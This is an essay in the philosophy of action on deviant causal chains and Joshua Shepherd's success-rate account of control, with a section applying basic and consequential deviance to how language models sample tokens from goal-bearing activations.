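# Control and skill as the mark of non-deviant action, applied to AI systems

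## What is missing when an intention succeeds by accident?

In the philosophy of action, a deviant causal chain is one in which an intention causes the intended result, but so accidentally that it would be wrong to say the agent brought it about intentionally. Philosophers have argued over such cases for more than fifty years, mainly because they make trouble for the most widely held theory of intentional action. One family of answers holds that accidental successes lack control, meaning that the agent could not bring about the result again by the same route if circumstances shifted a little. That answer concerns patterns of success and their causes, not human bodies in particular, so the same question arises for a large language model, a computer program that generates text. When a model produces exactly the sentence it was in some sense heading for, it may have controlled that outcome or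 merely been lucky.

### The causal theory and the climber

A person's arm can go up because she raises it, or because someone tickles her in her sleep. What does the first event have that the second lacks? According to the causal theory of action, it has the right mental cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the theory a general form: a bodily movement is an intentional action if and only if certain mental states cause it. Donald Davidson, the American philosopher who pioneered the contemporary version in 1963, took the relevant states to be a desire for some end and a belief that the action would serve it. Most later causal theorists give the main role to an intention, because an intention settles what the agent is going to do and a desire does not. (Plenty of people want clean teeth and never set off for the dentist.)

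The main argument for explaining actions by their causes uses the example of Larry, who goes to the barber. He wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he believes the barber can supply both. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went for the haircut. Davidson held that only the desire for the haircut explains the trip, because only that desire caused him to go. Anyone who rejects the causal theory needs another account of the difference between the two desires.

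An intentional action must be caused by the agent's mental states, but not just any causing will do. Davidson (1973) gave the best-known counterexample to his own theory in *Freedom to Act*. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This want and belief unnerve him so badly that his grip loosens. They caused exactly the movement they gave him reason to make, yet he never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally.

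The theory still fails if it requires an intention, and not just a want and a belief like the climber's. *The contours of control* (Shepherd, 2013) retells a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele in which a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. Having this intention unnerves him, and his hand starts to shake uncontrollably and knocks the glass over. His intention caused a movement of the intended kind, but he did not knock the glass over intentionally.

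The usual response is that the intention must cause the behaviour "in the right way", but that phrase is only a placeholder. Davidson considered filling it by adding another mental state to the chain: perhaps the climber's belief and want must first cause him to want to loosen his hold. But this new want might also have caused the loosening by making him nervous. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way. He thought that a complete list of conditions would amount to a law connecting attitudes with actions, and that the search for a strict law of that sort would end in frustration. He still held that acting freely is a causal power, but he gave up on defining it. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, argues that this pessimism contains a real insight. Most causal theorists have been less willing to stop there, since a theory that cannot distinguish the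 philosopher's accident from an ordinary shove leaves out something important.

### Where the chain goes wrong

In the cases of the climber and the glass, the fault lies between the mental state and the agent's own behaviour, which philosophers call basic (or primary) deviance. In consequential (or secondary) deviance, the fault lies between the behaviour and its result. Davidson's example, which he credits to Daniel Bennett, is a man who shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The man fired intentionally, so nothing went wrong between his intention and the movement of his finger, but he did not kill the victim intentionally. Tertiary deviance concerns how the intention itself arose. Suppose that someone's reasons for voting bring on a fever, and the fever produces the intention to vote. The person may then carry out that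 intention normally. Shepherd sets tertiary deviance aside, because an account of how an agent carries out an intention need not cover where the intention came from.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, theorists usually handle consequential deviance by appeal to the agent's plan. On this view, the killing in the pigs case was not intentional because the gunman planned to kill with a bullet, but pigs caused the death. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, objects that this remedy fails because it replaces the gunman's intention with a more specific one, for which new deviant cases will arise. Suppose the gunman plans to kill the victim by hitting him in the chest. The bullet hits his chest, but a bulletproof vest stops it, and he dies by falling on a knife. We can keep adding detail to the plan, but it will soon contain more than any real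 gunman has in mind.

That objection seems answerable, since most people who shoot at someone do expect the bullet to do the killing. Di Nucci has a harder case. Ian shoots at Jen, and the bullet follows the planned path exactly, but only because an invisible superhero caught it in mid-flight and steered it. The outcome matches Ian's plan completely, yet it seems wrong to credit him with the killing. If so, matching the plan is not enough to rule out deviance, even of the consequential kind.

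The plan helps even less with basic deviance. Moving one's hand is so simple that an agent may have no plan for doing it, in which case the shaking can't depart from one. According to the encyclopedia's notes, there are several proposals for basic deviance, but none is standard.

### Control, and the threat of a circle

Schlosser, in *Bending it Like Beckham*, describes the structure that the hardest cases share. A mental state R gives the agent reason to perform some action. R causes an intermediate state N, and N causes a movement M, which would have counted as the action if N had not caused it. N is typically something like severe nervousness, which appears to undermine the agent's control over the movement. In the glass case, R is the intention, N is the agitation, and M is the jerk of the hand. Schlosser had said in an earlier paper that every case of deviance contains an event that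 undermines control in this way. Jesús Aguilar likewise writes, in a passage that Shepherd quotes, that all the cases exhibit "the undermining of agential control" and that any plausible solution is an attempt to restore it. The diagnosis also fits the case of the pigs, because the person who fires the rifle does not control where the startled herd runs.

One possible reason the causal theory is so open to losses of control comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1978 criticism of it, which Aguilar (2020) reconstructs in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*. The theory distinguishes actions by their causes, but those causes may be over by the time the movement begins, so the agent can lose control after they end. Frankfurt thought that a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it is going on. An agent can guide a movement without doing anything. A driver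 coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and never touch the brake, but she is guiding the car as long as she is ready and able to correct it. The climber is not in that position while his fingers are slipping.

Causal theorists have tried to build something like this into the causal chain. Schlosser requires that the intention cause the movement in virtue of its content, meaning what it is an intention to do. He argues that nervousness has no such content, so a movement that comes about through nervousness is not a response to what the agent intended. Di Nucci does not grant that last step, which Schlosser had treated as trivial. His objection has some force, because the thought of dropping a man is what unnerves the climber, and an intention to scratch his nose would not have loosened his grip.

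John Bishop tried a different repair. He required the movement to be sensitive to the intention, meaning that a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. The philosopher's tremor fails that test. But Christopher Peacocke had described a case that passes it, in which a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from the brain and stimulates the patient's nerves so that the body does exactly what the patient intended. Peacocke held that the resulting movement is not the patient's own action. Bishop therefore added that any feedback about the movement must return to the patient's brain, not just the helper's. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* replies that the neurophysiologist could pass the feedback along, and that this enriched example would meet both of Bishop's conditions and still be deviant. It is less obvious that the example is deviant.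 If the helper relays everything faithfully in both directions, the patient seems much like someone with an unusual kind of nerve. Bishop himself accepted that an assistant who merely holds two wires together, so that the patient's nerve signals can pass, does not reduce the patient's control.

These repairs are all attempts to capture control, so we could instead define non-deviant causation directly, by saying that an intention causes behaviour in the right way when the agent controls the behaviour. We would then need to define control. Shepherd first proposes that an agent exercises control to the degree that her behaviour matches her intention, provided that the intention causes the behaviour non-deviantly. Without that proviso, the philosopher's shaking hand would count as a fine exercise of control. But the proviso makes the two definitions circular, so they don't help someone who is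 unsure whether the climber's case is deviant.

The same circularity can arise in a more scientific account. Wayne Wu explains an agent's control by how an intention directs attention, so that the agent settles on one pairing of something to respond to with a response, out of many possible pairings. His condition requires the intention to direct "appropriate" attention. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, objects that the word "appropriate" assumes what needs explaining, because the link between intention and attention could itself be deviant, and ruling that out requires a prior account of deviance. Di Nucci identifies a related problem for theories that define action by control. If controlling is something the agent does, then it is already an action. He therefore prefers Frankfurt's notion of guidance, which an agent can have while doing nothing.

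### Aguilar's proposal: a reliable mechanism

A way out would be to find a mark of control that can be described without the word "control" or any closely related term. Aguilar (2012), in *Basic causal deviance, action repertoires, and reliability*, proposes reliability. As Shepherd reports the idea, the mechanism that produces an intentional action must be reliable. If the glass were a few centimetres to the left, or the philosopher slightly calmer, the agitated, shaking hand would mostly miss, while the ordinary route from intention through arm to glass would succeed nearly every time. This comparison requires only a way to identify a mechanism and a count of how often it produces what the agent intends, so it doesn't presuppose a verdict about which route was deviant.

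Aguilar offers this as a sufficient condition, and applies it only to basic actions that involve bodily movement. Shepherd thinks it is on the right track but says too little about circumstances. This matters because a mechanism is reliable only relative to a set of circumstances. A free-throw shooter who rarely misses in an empty gym may miss often in front of a hostile crowd, so we need to specify which settings count. Shepherd first defines the possession of control, as a capacity that can be measured by success rates over a suitable set of circumstances, and then says what makes a single success non-deviant.

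Di Nucci takes the failure of earlier repairs as a reason to stop trying to fix the causal theory and to look for an account of action based on guidance. Timothy Williamson, whom Shepherd quotes, also writes as though deviant causal chains had already defeated the theory, and regards later attempts to save it as ad hoc complications that have not worked.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. A sampling routine draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the sequence. The process repeats with the longer sequence until the reply is complete.

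The formula contains a setting called temperature. If token *i* has score *z_i*, and *T* is the temperature, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 flattens them to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. By convention, a temperature of zero means that the routine always takes the top-scoring token, and chance drops out.

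The draws are random only in a weak sense, because the computer generates them from a starting number, the seed. The same model with the same input, settings and seed should produce the same output, though small rounding differences between runs can sometimes change the result. Changing only the seed is the closest thing to letting an agent try again in the same situation.

The input consists of the prompt, which is the wording of the request, and the context, which is everything else the model receives with it, such as earlier turns of the conversation, documents, or the results of tools like a web search. The same prompt, such as "Write a limerick about a dentist", can appear in very different contexts.

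The model turns input tokens into output scores through a series of layers. Each layer computes internal activations, which are large arrays of numbers, from those of the layer before. If a model represents a goal while generating text, these activations are the natural place to look for it. Researchers can record them during a run, and can also change them to see how that affects the output.

### What basic deviance would be in a model

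Basic deviance in a model would be a fault in the route from a goal that its activations represent to the text it emits. Suppose that a pattern in the activations represents the goal of ending a reply with the word "harbour". Normally, this pattern raises the scores of words that lead up to "harbour", and then of "harbour" itself. On a deviant route, the pattern instead disrupts the layers after it, the scores flatten until hundreds of words are about equally likely, and the sampling routine happens to draw "harbour". The goal caused the output, and the output fits the goal, but the goal had its effect through a disruption, much as an intention has its effect through nervousness in the philosopher's example.

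This is different from coincidence. If the goal had not affected the scores and "harbour" had come up anyway, there would be no causal chain from goal to result that could be deviant. Randomness in sampling is not a fault in itself. When the goal raises the probability of "harbour" to 0.9 and the routine draws it, the draw is part of the normal route. Cases in between are harder to classify. A goal might raise the right word's probability from one in a thousand to one in fifty, and the word might then come up. The success would still depend heavily on luck, even though the goal had worked through the usual mechanism.

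The more distant kinds of deviance also have counterparts in AI systems. A model might write a script to delete a file, but the script lacks the permission it needs, its error messages fill the disk, and an automatic clean-up removes the file. This case is like the one with the pigs, because the deviance begins only after the model has produced its text. In a counterpart of tertiary deviance, a goal would enter the model's activations through a fluke in processing, and everything after that would run normally.

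All of this assumes that models represent goals and that these goals help produce their text. That is an empirical question, and fluent prose is not enough to answer it. Nobody could identify the deviant route from the finished reply either, because "harbour" looks the same whichever route produced it. To tell the routes apart, an investigator would have to run the model many times under varied conditions or trace the activations that led to the word.

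## What is it to have control over what one does?

When someone does something that looks lucky, the natural test is to ask her to do it again. A single bullseye thrown over the shoulder may be luck, but if she can repeat it from different spots, in bad light and with people talking, we stop calling it luck. Shepherd bases his account of possessing control on this test. To apply it, we need to know what the agent was trying to do, how close she had to come for a try to count as a success, and which circumstances the tries should cover.

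### Plan-states

Shepherd uses the term "plan-state" for a mental state whose content is what the agent is trying to do. To be a plan-state, a mental state must represent something as to be done, so that it sets a goal. It must also help bring that thing about, or at least help cause attempts at it. Finally, it must be a state of the agent, not of some sub-system inside her. Intentions are the standard example, but Shepherd leaves room for desires, urges, some emotions, perhaps pains, and bundles of such states working together.

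The last condition excludes, for example, the states of a person's early visual system. An engineer might well call the processing there controlled, but the person is not the one controlling it. Shepherd relies on intuition to distinguish the agent from its sub-systems. This is acceptable for people, whose beliefs and intentions we already know how to talk about, but it helps less with a language model, where it is unclear which states would belong to the agent.

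Shepherd adds a causal condition, that the state must move the agent towards the goal at least partly because its content sets out a way to get there, and not by accident. His earlier paper on control said that the state must be able to play a "non-deviant causal role". This looks like the old circularity, since non-accidental causation was what we wanted to explain. It may be only a limited problem, though, because the condition concerns what kind of state the agent is in, whereas the problem of deviance concerns what the state did on one occasion. An intention to knock over a glass is the kind of state that usually moves an arm in the planned direction, so it is a plan-state even when it makes the philosopher's hand shake.

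For the content of a plan, Shepherd borrows a model from the philosopher Myles Brand, who represented a plan as an ordered triple:

Φ = ⟨A, h, g⟩

Here *A* is a set of types of behaviour, *h* is a function that orders them by how they depend on one another, and *g* picks out the results that are the plan's goals. A plan for shaving includes putting on cream and passing a razor over the skin, and *h* puts the cream first. Brand included *g* because two people can do the same things in the same order and still have different plans. Suppose you follow a cake recipe because you want a cake, and I follow it because I want to test the recipe. If the cake is inedible, your plan has failed, but mine may be complete because I have tested the recipe.

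Complex plans can contain branches, back-ups and second-best outcomes. A plan need not be in words, since it might be a map or a mental image, but a picture of a finished cake would show only the goal, not the steps.

Behaviour can match one part of a plan and miss another. Someone may perform every step well but in the wrong order, and still reach the goal. Or they may perform the steps well and miss the goal because the plan was bad. Shepherd's son once planned to enjoy a piece of cherry candy by snatching it from his father's hand. He may have snatched it well, but the candy was cola-flavoured. Content approximation, the closeness of the match between behaviour and plan, is therefore always closeness in some respect, and anyone who measures it has to say which.

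### Frankie's home run

Shepherd requires very little for an agent to have a plan-state. The agent may systematically aim too high, as long as she can carry out some part of the plan. He calls the powers by which an agent causes things "causal potency". If, in some circumstances, a plan-state can help cause behaviour that fits the plan completely, the agent has "perfect-level" potency in those circumstances. If it can help cause only a partial fit, she has potency at that lower level.

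An intention can be potent, meaning that it has the power to produce an outcome, without giving the agent control over that outcome. Suppose Frankie is a hopeless baseball player who has never hit a home run. At practice, when his coach puts the ball on a tee, he hits the tee more often than the ball. But he has just seen a film that persuaded him that he only needs to believe in himself. So he shuts his eyes, intends to swing hard and hit a home run, and sends the ball just over the fence. In exactly those circumstances, Frankie's intention had the power to produce a home run, because it did produce one. Yet he had no real control over whether he hit it, even if he had some control over swinging the bat.

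We can see what Frankie lacks by keeping his intention fixed and changing other things slightly. The ball might arrive one mile per hour faster or an inch higher, his muscles might be a little more tired, or the bat might follow a slightly different arc. Frankie would miss in nearly all of these cases. A good hitter would also miss often, but less often, because she can adjust to some of the changes. Shepherd concludes that an agent with control can carry out her plan repeatedly, and flexibly when circumstances are not quite what she expected.

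Frankie doesn't have to bat again to establish this, because the circumstances are possible ones and need never arise. So requiring repeatability doesn't rule out control on a first attempt. As Shepherd points out, a beginner can have control if she would have succeeded often enough in similar circumstances.

### The definition

Shepherd's definition of possessing control, which he labels PC, turns this test into a measurement. In slightly simplified wording, an agent J possesses control to degree DR, for a plan-state P, at a level of content approximation L and in a set of circumstances C, if and only if:

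- J reaches L in a proportion DR of the circumstances in C;
- C is well selected; and
- P helps to cause what J does in every one of those circumstances.

The degree is a simple fraction:

DR = (number of circumstances in C where J reaches L or better) / (number of circumstances in C)

L is the standard an attempt has to meet, and whoever measures the rate can set it high or low. P stays the same throughout, so the rate measures how well J would carry out this plan, not how she would behave if she wanted something else. Bishop's sensitivity test instead varies the intention. The causal requirement excludes circumstances in which J's behaviour matches her plan only by coincidence, as when she means to raise her arm and a friend happens to lift it.

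PC does not exclude lucky successes from the count. If Frankie would hit a home run in one circumstance out of a thousand, that home run counts, and his degree of control is 0.001. Shepherd hopes to avoid the circle by treating this kind of luck as a low rate of success. But easy successes then count as fully as difficult ones, which makes the account vulnerable to the philosopher Carlotta Pavese's case about losing a lottery.

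Shepherd illustrates PC with Bill, who throws a dart in each of 100 circumstances and intends to hit the bullseye every time. His dart hits the bullseye 11 times, lands within one inch of it 46 times, and lands within five inches 82 times, so his degree of control is 0.11 at the perfect level, 0.46 at the one-inch level and 0.82 at the five-inch level.

No single one of these figures is Bill's real degree of control. Another player might also hit 11 bullseyes but scatter the other 89 darts across the wall. The two players would have the same control at the perfect level but very different control at the others. We could also score Bill's stance, his release of the dart or the direction of his attention, and learn more about how he throws from each.

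### Control over a goal

We can use PC to compare agents fairly only if they have the same plan, and experts and beginners usually don't. In another of Shepherd's examples, Bill is a professional darts player and Torrey is a pub player who thinks he is good. Both want to hit the triple-twenty, a narrow strip of the board worth 60 points. Bill's plan is likely to be more detailed, with particular ways of standing, gripping the dart and directing his attention. He also has more plans to choose from. Part of his advantage lies in these plans, and we would miss that part if we asked only how well each man carries out his own plan.

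Shepherd therefore adds a second measure, GC, which keeps the goal fixed and lets the plan vary. An agent's degree of control with respect to a goal is the rate at which she achieves it across a well-selected set of circumstances. In each circumstance, some plan-state containing the goal must help to cause what she does.

An agent's scores on PC and GC can differ. A boy who is good at snatching candy but bad at recognising flavours would score well on PC for the snatch and badly on GC for getting cherry. We can't tell from a low GC score alone whether the agent had a bad plan or carried out a good one badly, so we often need both measures to find out what went wrong.

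### Hot, cold, narrow and wide

In his earlier paper, Shepherd measures the effect of pressure separately. His example is Nic, a basketball player who makes 91 per cent of his free throws, which are unguarded shots from a fixed line. Nic's team is one point behind with no time left. The crowd is screaming, and he has missed his last three free throws. He misses again. He needs the ability to calm his nerves and shoot as he normally does. It would be odd to blame a lack of motivation, since he is trying as hard as he can.

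Shepherd calls Nic's fear "interfering motivation", meaning any desire, urge or fear that tends to undermine an intention in normal agents, whether or not it does so this time. For example, Jim and Kim both want to lose weight, and both love a high-calorie beer. Jim intends to lose 15 pounds but loses 7, because he often gives in. Kim can deal with her interfering motivation, and she loses the 10 pounds she intends to lose. Hot control is an agent's success rate in circumstances with interfering motivation, and cold control is the rate in circumstances without it. Nic's 91 per cent presumably comes mostly from calmer shots than this one, so it is weak evidence of his hot control.

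Control can also be narrow or wide. To measure narrow control, we hold everything outside the agent constant and let her own condition vary. A dart player's thoughts, attention and tiredness change from one throw to the next, and the less these changes spoil her aim, the greater her narrow control. To measure wide control, we let the surroundings vary too. A pub player may throw well in his usual pub with his own darts but much worse elsewhere, while a professional throws well in almost any venue with almost any darts.

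These distinctions are independent, so a set can be hot and narrow or cold and wide. Hot and wide sets are the most like real life. Shepherd's example of someone who excels in them is Michael Jordan, who played a game of the 1997 NBA Finals with the flu. Jordan was visibly weak, but he scored 38 points, including the winning three-point shot with 25 seconds left. One game gives only limited evidence of his success-rate in such conditions. Cold and narrow sets are more like a laboratory, where we can see the effect of one factor because fewer others interfere.

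### Which circumstances should we count?

All these measures depend on which circumstances are included, and a badly chosen set can produce almost any number. If the set contains only Frankie's home run and one miss, his success rate is 0.5, which no professional could match, and one more miss lowers it to 0.33. Shepherd counts a set as large enough when adding members no longer makes much difference. Bill's hundred throws meet this standard fairly well, since one more bullseye would only raise his rate from 0.11 to 0.12.

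The set must be large, but its circumstances must also differ in ways that matter to success. Otherwise, we could fill it with a thousand near-copies of the lucky pitch and swing, and Frankie would hit a home run in nearly all of them. Shepherd says that choosing the circumstances well is roughly like building an accurate causal model of the agent in her surroundings. We have to state which factors stay fixed and which vary, and sometimes how far they vary and how probable each value is. We also have to specify what powers the agent has, because tools and training increase control, and injury reduces it.

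The right choice depends partly on what we want to find out. A coach who is choosing someone to take a penalty in a final needs to know about hot control. A physiotherapist studying the same player's kick may prefer to leave the crowd out. Shepherd allows many well-selected sets for the same agent and goal, provided that each is informative. (He is stricter about judging a single success, for which he requires a comprehensive set, built outward from the actual occasion.)

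An agent may therefore have different degrees of control over different sets. Shepherd gives the deliberately over-precise figures of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.26. He resists merging the sets to get the agent's basic level of control, because a set is chosen to learn how particular factors, such as stress or fatigue, affect the agent, and a merged figure hides that. A simple average of his three numbers is about 0.59. Someone who scored 0.59 on every set would have the same average, but would be a much better choice for the conditions in which the first agent scores 0.26.

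The average also depends on how much weight each set gets. If the worst set gets a tenth of the weight and the other two share the rest equally, the average is 0.70. If the worst set gets eight tenths, the average drops to 0.36, and neither weighting describes the agent more accurately than the other.

Merging can still be useful when factors interact. Noise and tiredness might each be harmless alone but ruin performance together, and we would miss this if we never varied both at once. But Shepherd thinks we should generally keep the figures separate. He writes that possession of control looks "more like a multi-dimensional histogram than a single number". A histogram is a chart of how often each result occurs, and this one would also have dimensions for fatigue, pressure, surroundings and whatever else affects the results. Often we won't be able to say simply which of two people has more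 control. When we say that Bill has more control than Torrey, we usually assume normal conditions without specifying them.

### What lies behind the numbers?

Something about an agent must account for its success-rate. Shepherd identifies an agent's control with whichever package of her causal properties is enough, in the case at hand, to bring about her pattern of results. He doesn't want to identify this package with an ability, because philosophers usually understand abilities as abilities to act. He thinks action depends on control, so explaining control in terms of abilities to act would be circular.

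Shepherd prefers an account based on dispositions. A glass is fragile because it is disposed to break when someone drops or strikes it. Manley and Wasserman hold that an object has a disposition if it would behave in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of specified cases. This resembles PC, and it allows for a fragile glass that survives a fall. But they let the cases include any situation at all, which Shepherd thinks is too permissive. Whether someone could still make decisions after the death of the last black hole is irrelevant to her control over decisions now. He therefore speaks of dispositions-in-C, meaning how the agent is disposed to behave across a particular well-selected set of cases.

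Manley and Wasserman's own example supports Shepherd. Humans can't break one object, but a giant could break it easily. Another object breaks under light pressure but survives everything giants can do to it, because giants can't press lightly. Humans would call the second object fragile, and giants the first. Shepherd finds it reasonable to say that neither is more fragile in an unqualified sense, and the same goes for the control of agents who do well in different circumstances.

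Shepherd concedes that, for a single set of circumstances, it may sound empty to say that Bill hits the bullseye in 11 per cent of cases because he is disposed to hit it in 11 per cent of cases. He thinks the explanation gains content when we compare several sets. Suppose that a player's rate drops in loud pubs, late in the evening, and whenever his friends are watching. If his attention tends to wander in these settings, that one disposition explains all three drops and predicts a drop in other distracting places. A single success-rate is weak evidence about what makes an agent succeed, much weaker than a pattern across many sets.

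### Does control depend on who is measuring?

If control is a property of the agent, it shouldn't depend on a theorist's choices. Pavese argues that PC, as Shepherd words it, makes control depend on those choices. Under PC, J has control only if C is well selected, so if a theorist chooses a bad set, J has no control to any degree. Shepherd also thinks that nothing can be an agent without the capacity for control. A theorist's mistake could therefore stop J from being an agent, which is absurd.

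Pavese repairs the definition by moving the requirement that the set be well-selected to the other side of the "if and only if". Given a well-selected set C, J has control to degree DR with respect to C if and only if J's success rate across C is DR and the plan-state helps to cause J's behaviour. If the set is badly chosen, her definition doesn't apply, whereas the original implied something false about J.

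Shepherd might reply that PC was always relative to C, so a bad set would deprive J of control only *in C* and leave J's control in other sets unaffected. That would block the conclusion that J is not an agent. But it would still be strange to say that Bill lacks control in a set of circumstances just because somebody put too few of them in it, so the repair seems worth making. Shepherd can accept it without giving anything up, and Pavese herself thinks it fits the rest of what he says.

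Which sets are worth choosing still depends partly on what the theorist wants to know. This seems harmless. A car uses different amounts of fuel in the city and on the motorway, and the tester chooses which figure to report, but that choice doesn't change how the car burns fuel.

### Do we control our plans?

GC gives agents credit for the plans they come up with, so we might ask whether they also control their planning. Pavese argues that Shepherd has no good answer. Planning seems to be something we do, and on Shepherd's view every action involves control, which requires a plan-state. Planning would then require an earlier plan for how to plan, which would require another, and so on. Shepherd could avoid this regress by exempting planning from his theory, but the theory would then be incomplete. He could also deny that planning is always an action, but Pavese thinks this would be unattractive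 for a theory meant to explain the difference between actions and mere happenings.

The regress assumes that the agent must have produced each plan-state by planning, but PC doesn't require this. PC requires a plan-state to help cause the agent's behaviour, and that plan-state can be an urge, which agents often have without planning to. The regress ends at any plan-state that the agent came to have without planning.

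In a footnote to his earlier paper, Shepherd suggests that choosing between plans is itself a task, which an intention to decide what to do can start and guide. We can then treat control over the choice as control in service of that intention. This only moves the problem back a step unless we can say where the intention to decide came from. But *Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd 2014) distinguishes forming an intention, which an agent does, from acquiring one, which can happen to her.

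Shepherd gives the example of Dave, who stands in front of the milk in a shop. Dave wants to enjoy whole milk with his cereal, but he also wants to lose weight. Seeing the milk brings these desires into conflict and makes him uncertain what to buy. Shepherd follows Alfred Mele in holding that such uncertainty prompts an intention to decide. Dave's deliberation is then an action with a plan-state behind it, but he presumably did nothing to get that plan-state, so the regress stops there.

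Pavese disliked this solution, but Shepherd accepts its consequence that if someone acquires an intention without even brief deliberation, her acquiring it is not an action. This seems a minor drawback. When the phone rings and a woman reaches for it, her reaching is an action, but it is hard to find anything she did to acquire the intention to reach.

It is less clear what it means to control the *content* of a decision. Dave intends only to decide what to buy, and deciding on whole milk would satisfy that intention as well as deciding on skimmed. His success-rate under PC would therefore measure how reliably he reaches a decision, but not how he reaches a particular one. Shepherd raises this problem and answers it by comparing deliberation to a bodily skill. Sue, dancing freely to the Grateful Dead, swivels her hips without having planned to do so at that moment. The swivel is still intentional,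 because her intention to dance and her attention to the music drew it from a stock of practised movements. Deliberation similarly draws on practised mental operations, such as imagining, comparing and forming an intention. If Dave remembers that he promised his wife to stop buying whole milk, he may recognise that deciding on skimmed milk is appropriate. On Shepherd's proposal, that recognition gives his decision its content.

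*Deciding Under a Description* challenges the idea that an intention to decide is what makes a decision intentional. Such an intention gives Dave a reason to decide something, but it doesn't explain why he decides on skimmed milk for the reasons that favour it. If we amend the account to fix this, it no longer covers people who decide without considering any alternative. If the challenge succeeds, it would leave Shepherd without a full account of why decisions are intentional, but it wouldn't bring back the regress, which needs every plan-state to come from an earlier act of planning.

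We might still measure control over what Dave decides using GC with a more demanding goal, such as choosing the best option. Shepherd rejects such goals as a source of guidance, because Dave would have to deliberate to find out which option is best. But we could still use them to count successes, if Dave really has the goal and someone else can tell which choices meet it.

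## When does a single success count as controlled?

Success rates describe what an agent does across many circumstances, but the philosopher knocked over a glass only once. He may have excellent control over his hands and still knock it over by a lucky accident, so his general capacity doesn't settle whether he used it this time. Shepherd therefore asks whether this success came about by one of the causal routes through which the agent normally succeeds. A set of circumstances can be well-selected and still be unsuitable for that comparison.

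### Anxious but well rested

Shepherd gives the example of Tormund, who is anxious but well rested. Shepherd doesn't specify the task, so suppose Tormund is threading a needle. He does badly across a well-selected set of circumstances that holds his anxiety fixed, because his attention scatters, but he does well across one that holds his level of rest fixed, because his attention is more focused. If he threads the needle, his success is unusual for someone so anxious but fairly normal for someone so well rested, so it looks deviant against the first set and non-deviant against the second.

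Shepherd accepts neither verdict. The success-rate in each set is a fact about Tormund, but each set lets something vary that was already settled when he picked up the needle. We can't get the answer by combining the two rates either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he succeeds in 30 per cent of the anxious set, in which he is well rested half the time, and in 70 per cent of the rested set, in which he is anxious half the time. His success-rate when he is both anxious and well rested could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent. To find that rate, we have to look at the cases in which he is both.

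We therefore have to start from the actual occasion. Shepherd calls it "baptismal" because it determines what kind of circumstance we are asking about. We take a snapshot of the agent, including his anxiety, how rested he is and anything else that affects his performance. Then we work out how things could have gone differently from there, and how probable each variation is. The light might have been worse, a door might have slammed, or Tormund might have grown more anxious as he worked. The result is a comprehensive set, though it need not be infinite, and sometimes only a few factors matter.

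### The definition of non-deviance

Once we have a comprehensive set, Shepherd can define non-deviant causation. Take an agent J with a plan-state P, and an actual occasion T that belongs to a comprehensive set C. In slightly simplified wording, P causes J's behaviour non-deviantly on T, relative to C, if and only if:

- (a) the behaviour matches the content of P, or of part of P, to a level L that is within a sufficiently normal range for J across C;
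- (b) the causal pathways that produced the behaviour lead J to reach L across C with sufficient frequency, when J's behaviour takes them; and
- (c) P is among the causes of the behaviour.

The definition doesn't mention nerves, muscles, attention or any other mechanism. Shepherd thinks this is an advantage, because agents and their actions vary so much that probably no single mechanism makes every non-deviant action non-deviant. Whatever the mechanism, we ask how often it gets the agent to the level she reached.

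### Two routes to the same glass

We can illustrate the clauses with invented numbers for the philosopher's case. Suppose the comprehensive set contains 1,000 variations, each starting when he forms the intention to knock over the glass. He reaches out steadily in 900 of them, but in the other 100 the intention unnerves him and his hand shakes.

| Route | Times taken | Successes | Success-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
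| Steady reach | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Tremor | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 859 | 85.9% |

Suppose that on the actual occasion the tremor knocked over the glass. This success satisfies clause (a), because knocking over the glass is well within the philosopher's normal range, and clause (c), because his intention caused the tremor. But it fails clause (b), because the tremor knocks over the glass only 4 per cent of the time. The success is therefore deviant, even though he succeeds in 85.9 per cent of the set.

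The overall success rate is the same for all 859 successes, so it can't separate the 4 accidents from the 855 ordinary successes. Making the philosopher calmer would raise that rate, but a success caused by a tremor would still not be controlled.

A low overall success rate can also be misleading. Suppose the philosopher is so nervous that he trembles in 900 variations and reaches steadily in only 100. If each route works as often as before, he succeeds 131 times, or 13.1 per cent. A steady reach is still an excellent way to knock over a glass, and it would be odd to call it deviant because he rarely reaches steadily. But we might have to call it deviant under clause (a), if 13.1 per cent is too low to count as "sufficiently normal". Shepherd sets no threshold, so it seems best to read that clause leniently and rely mostly on clause (b) to distinguish deviant from non-deviant successes.

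It also matters that the set starts with the intention. If it started after the shaking began, every hit and miss in it would come about through the tremor. The philosopher's success might then count as non-deviant, because Shepherd accepts some equally rare successes as non-deviant when hits and misses come about in the same way. Starting with the intention seems right, since basic deviance concerns the whole route from the intention to the behaviour.

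### How finely should we describe a route?

The calculation assumes that we can sort the variations into steady reaches and tremors. In *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency* (Frost, Paul and Shepherd, 2021), Kim Frost finds the discussion of comprehensive sets "a little hand wavy" and suspects that it contains a hidden circularity. Building a causal model requires background knowledge, which here may include knowledge of which cases are deviant. If so, the definition would assume what it is supposed to explain.

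In the philosopher's case, we can avoid this by sorting the variations according to how his arm moves, but it is harder to say how finely to sort them. Even if we describe the route as a tremor with exactly that jerk in exactly that direction, it would often miss, because a comprehensive set also varies the position of the glass. The tremor would look reliable only if we also described the surroundings so narrowly that little remained except the original accident. We still have to judge how far the glass could have moved, and Shepherd gives no general rule for that.

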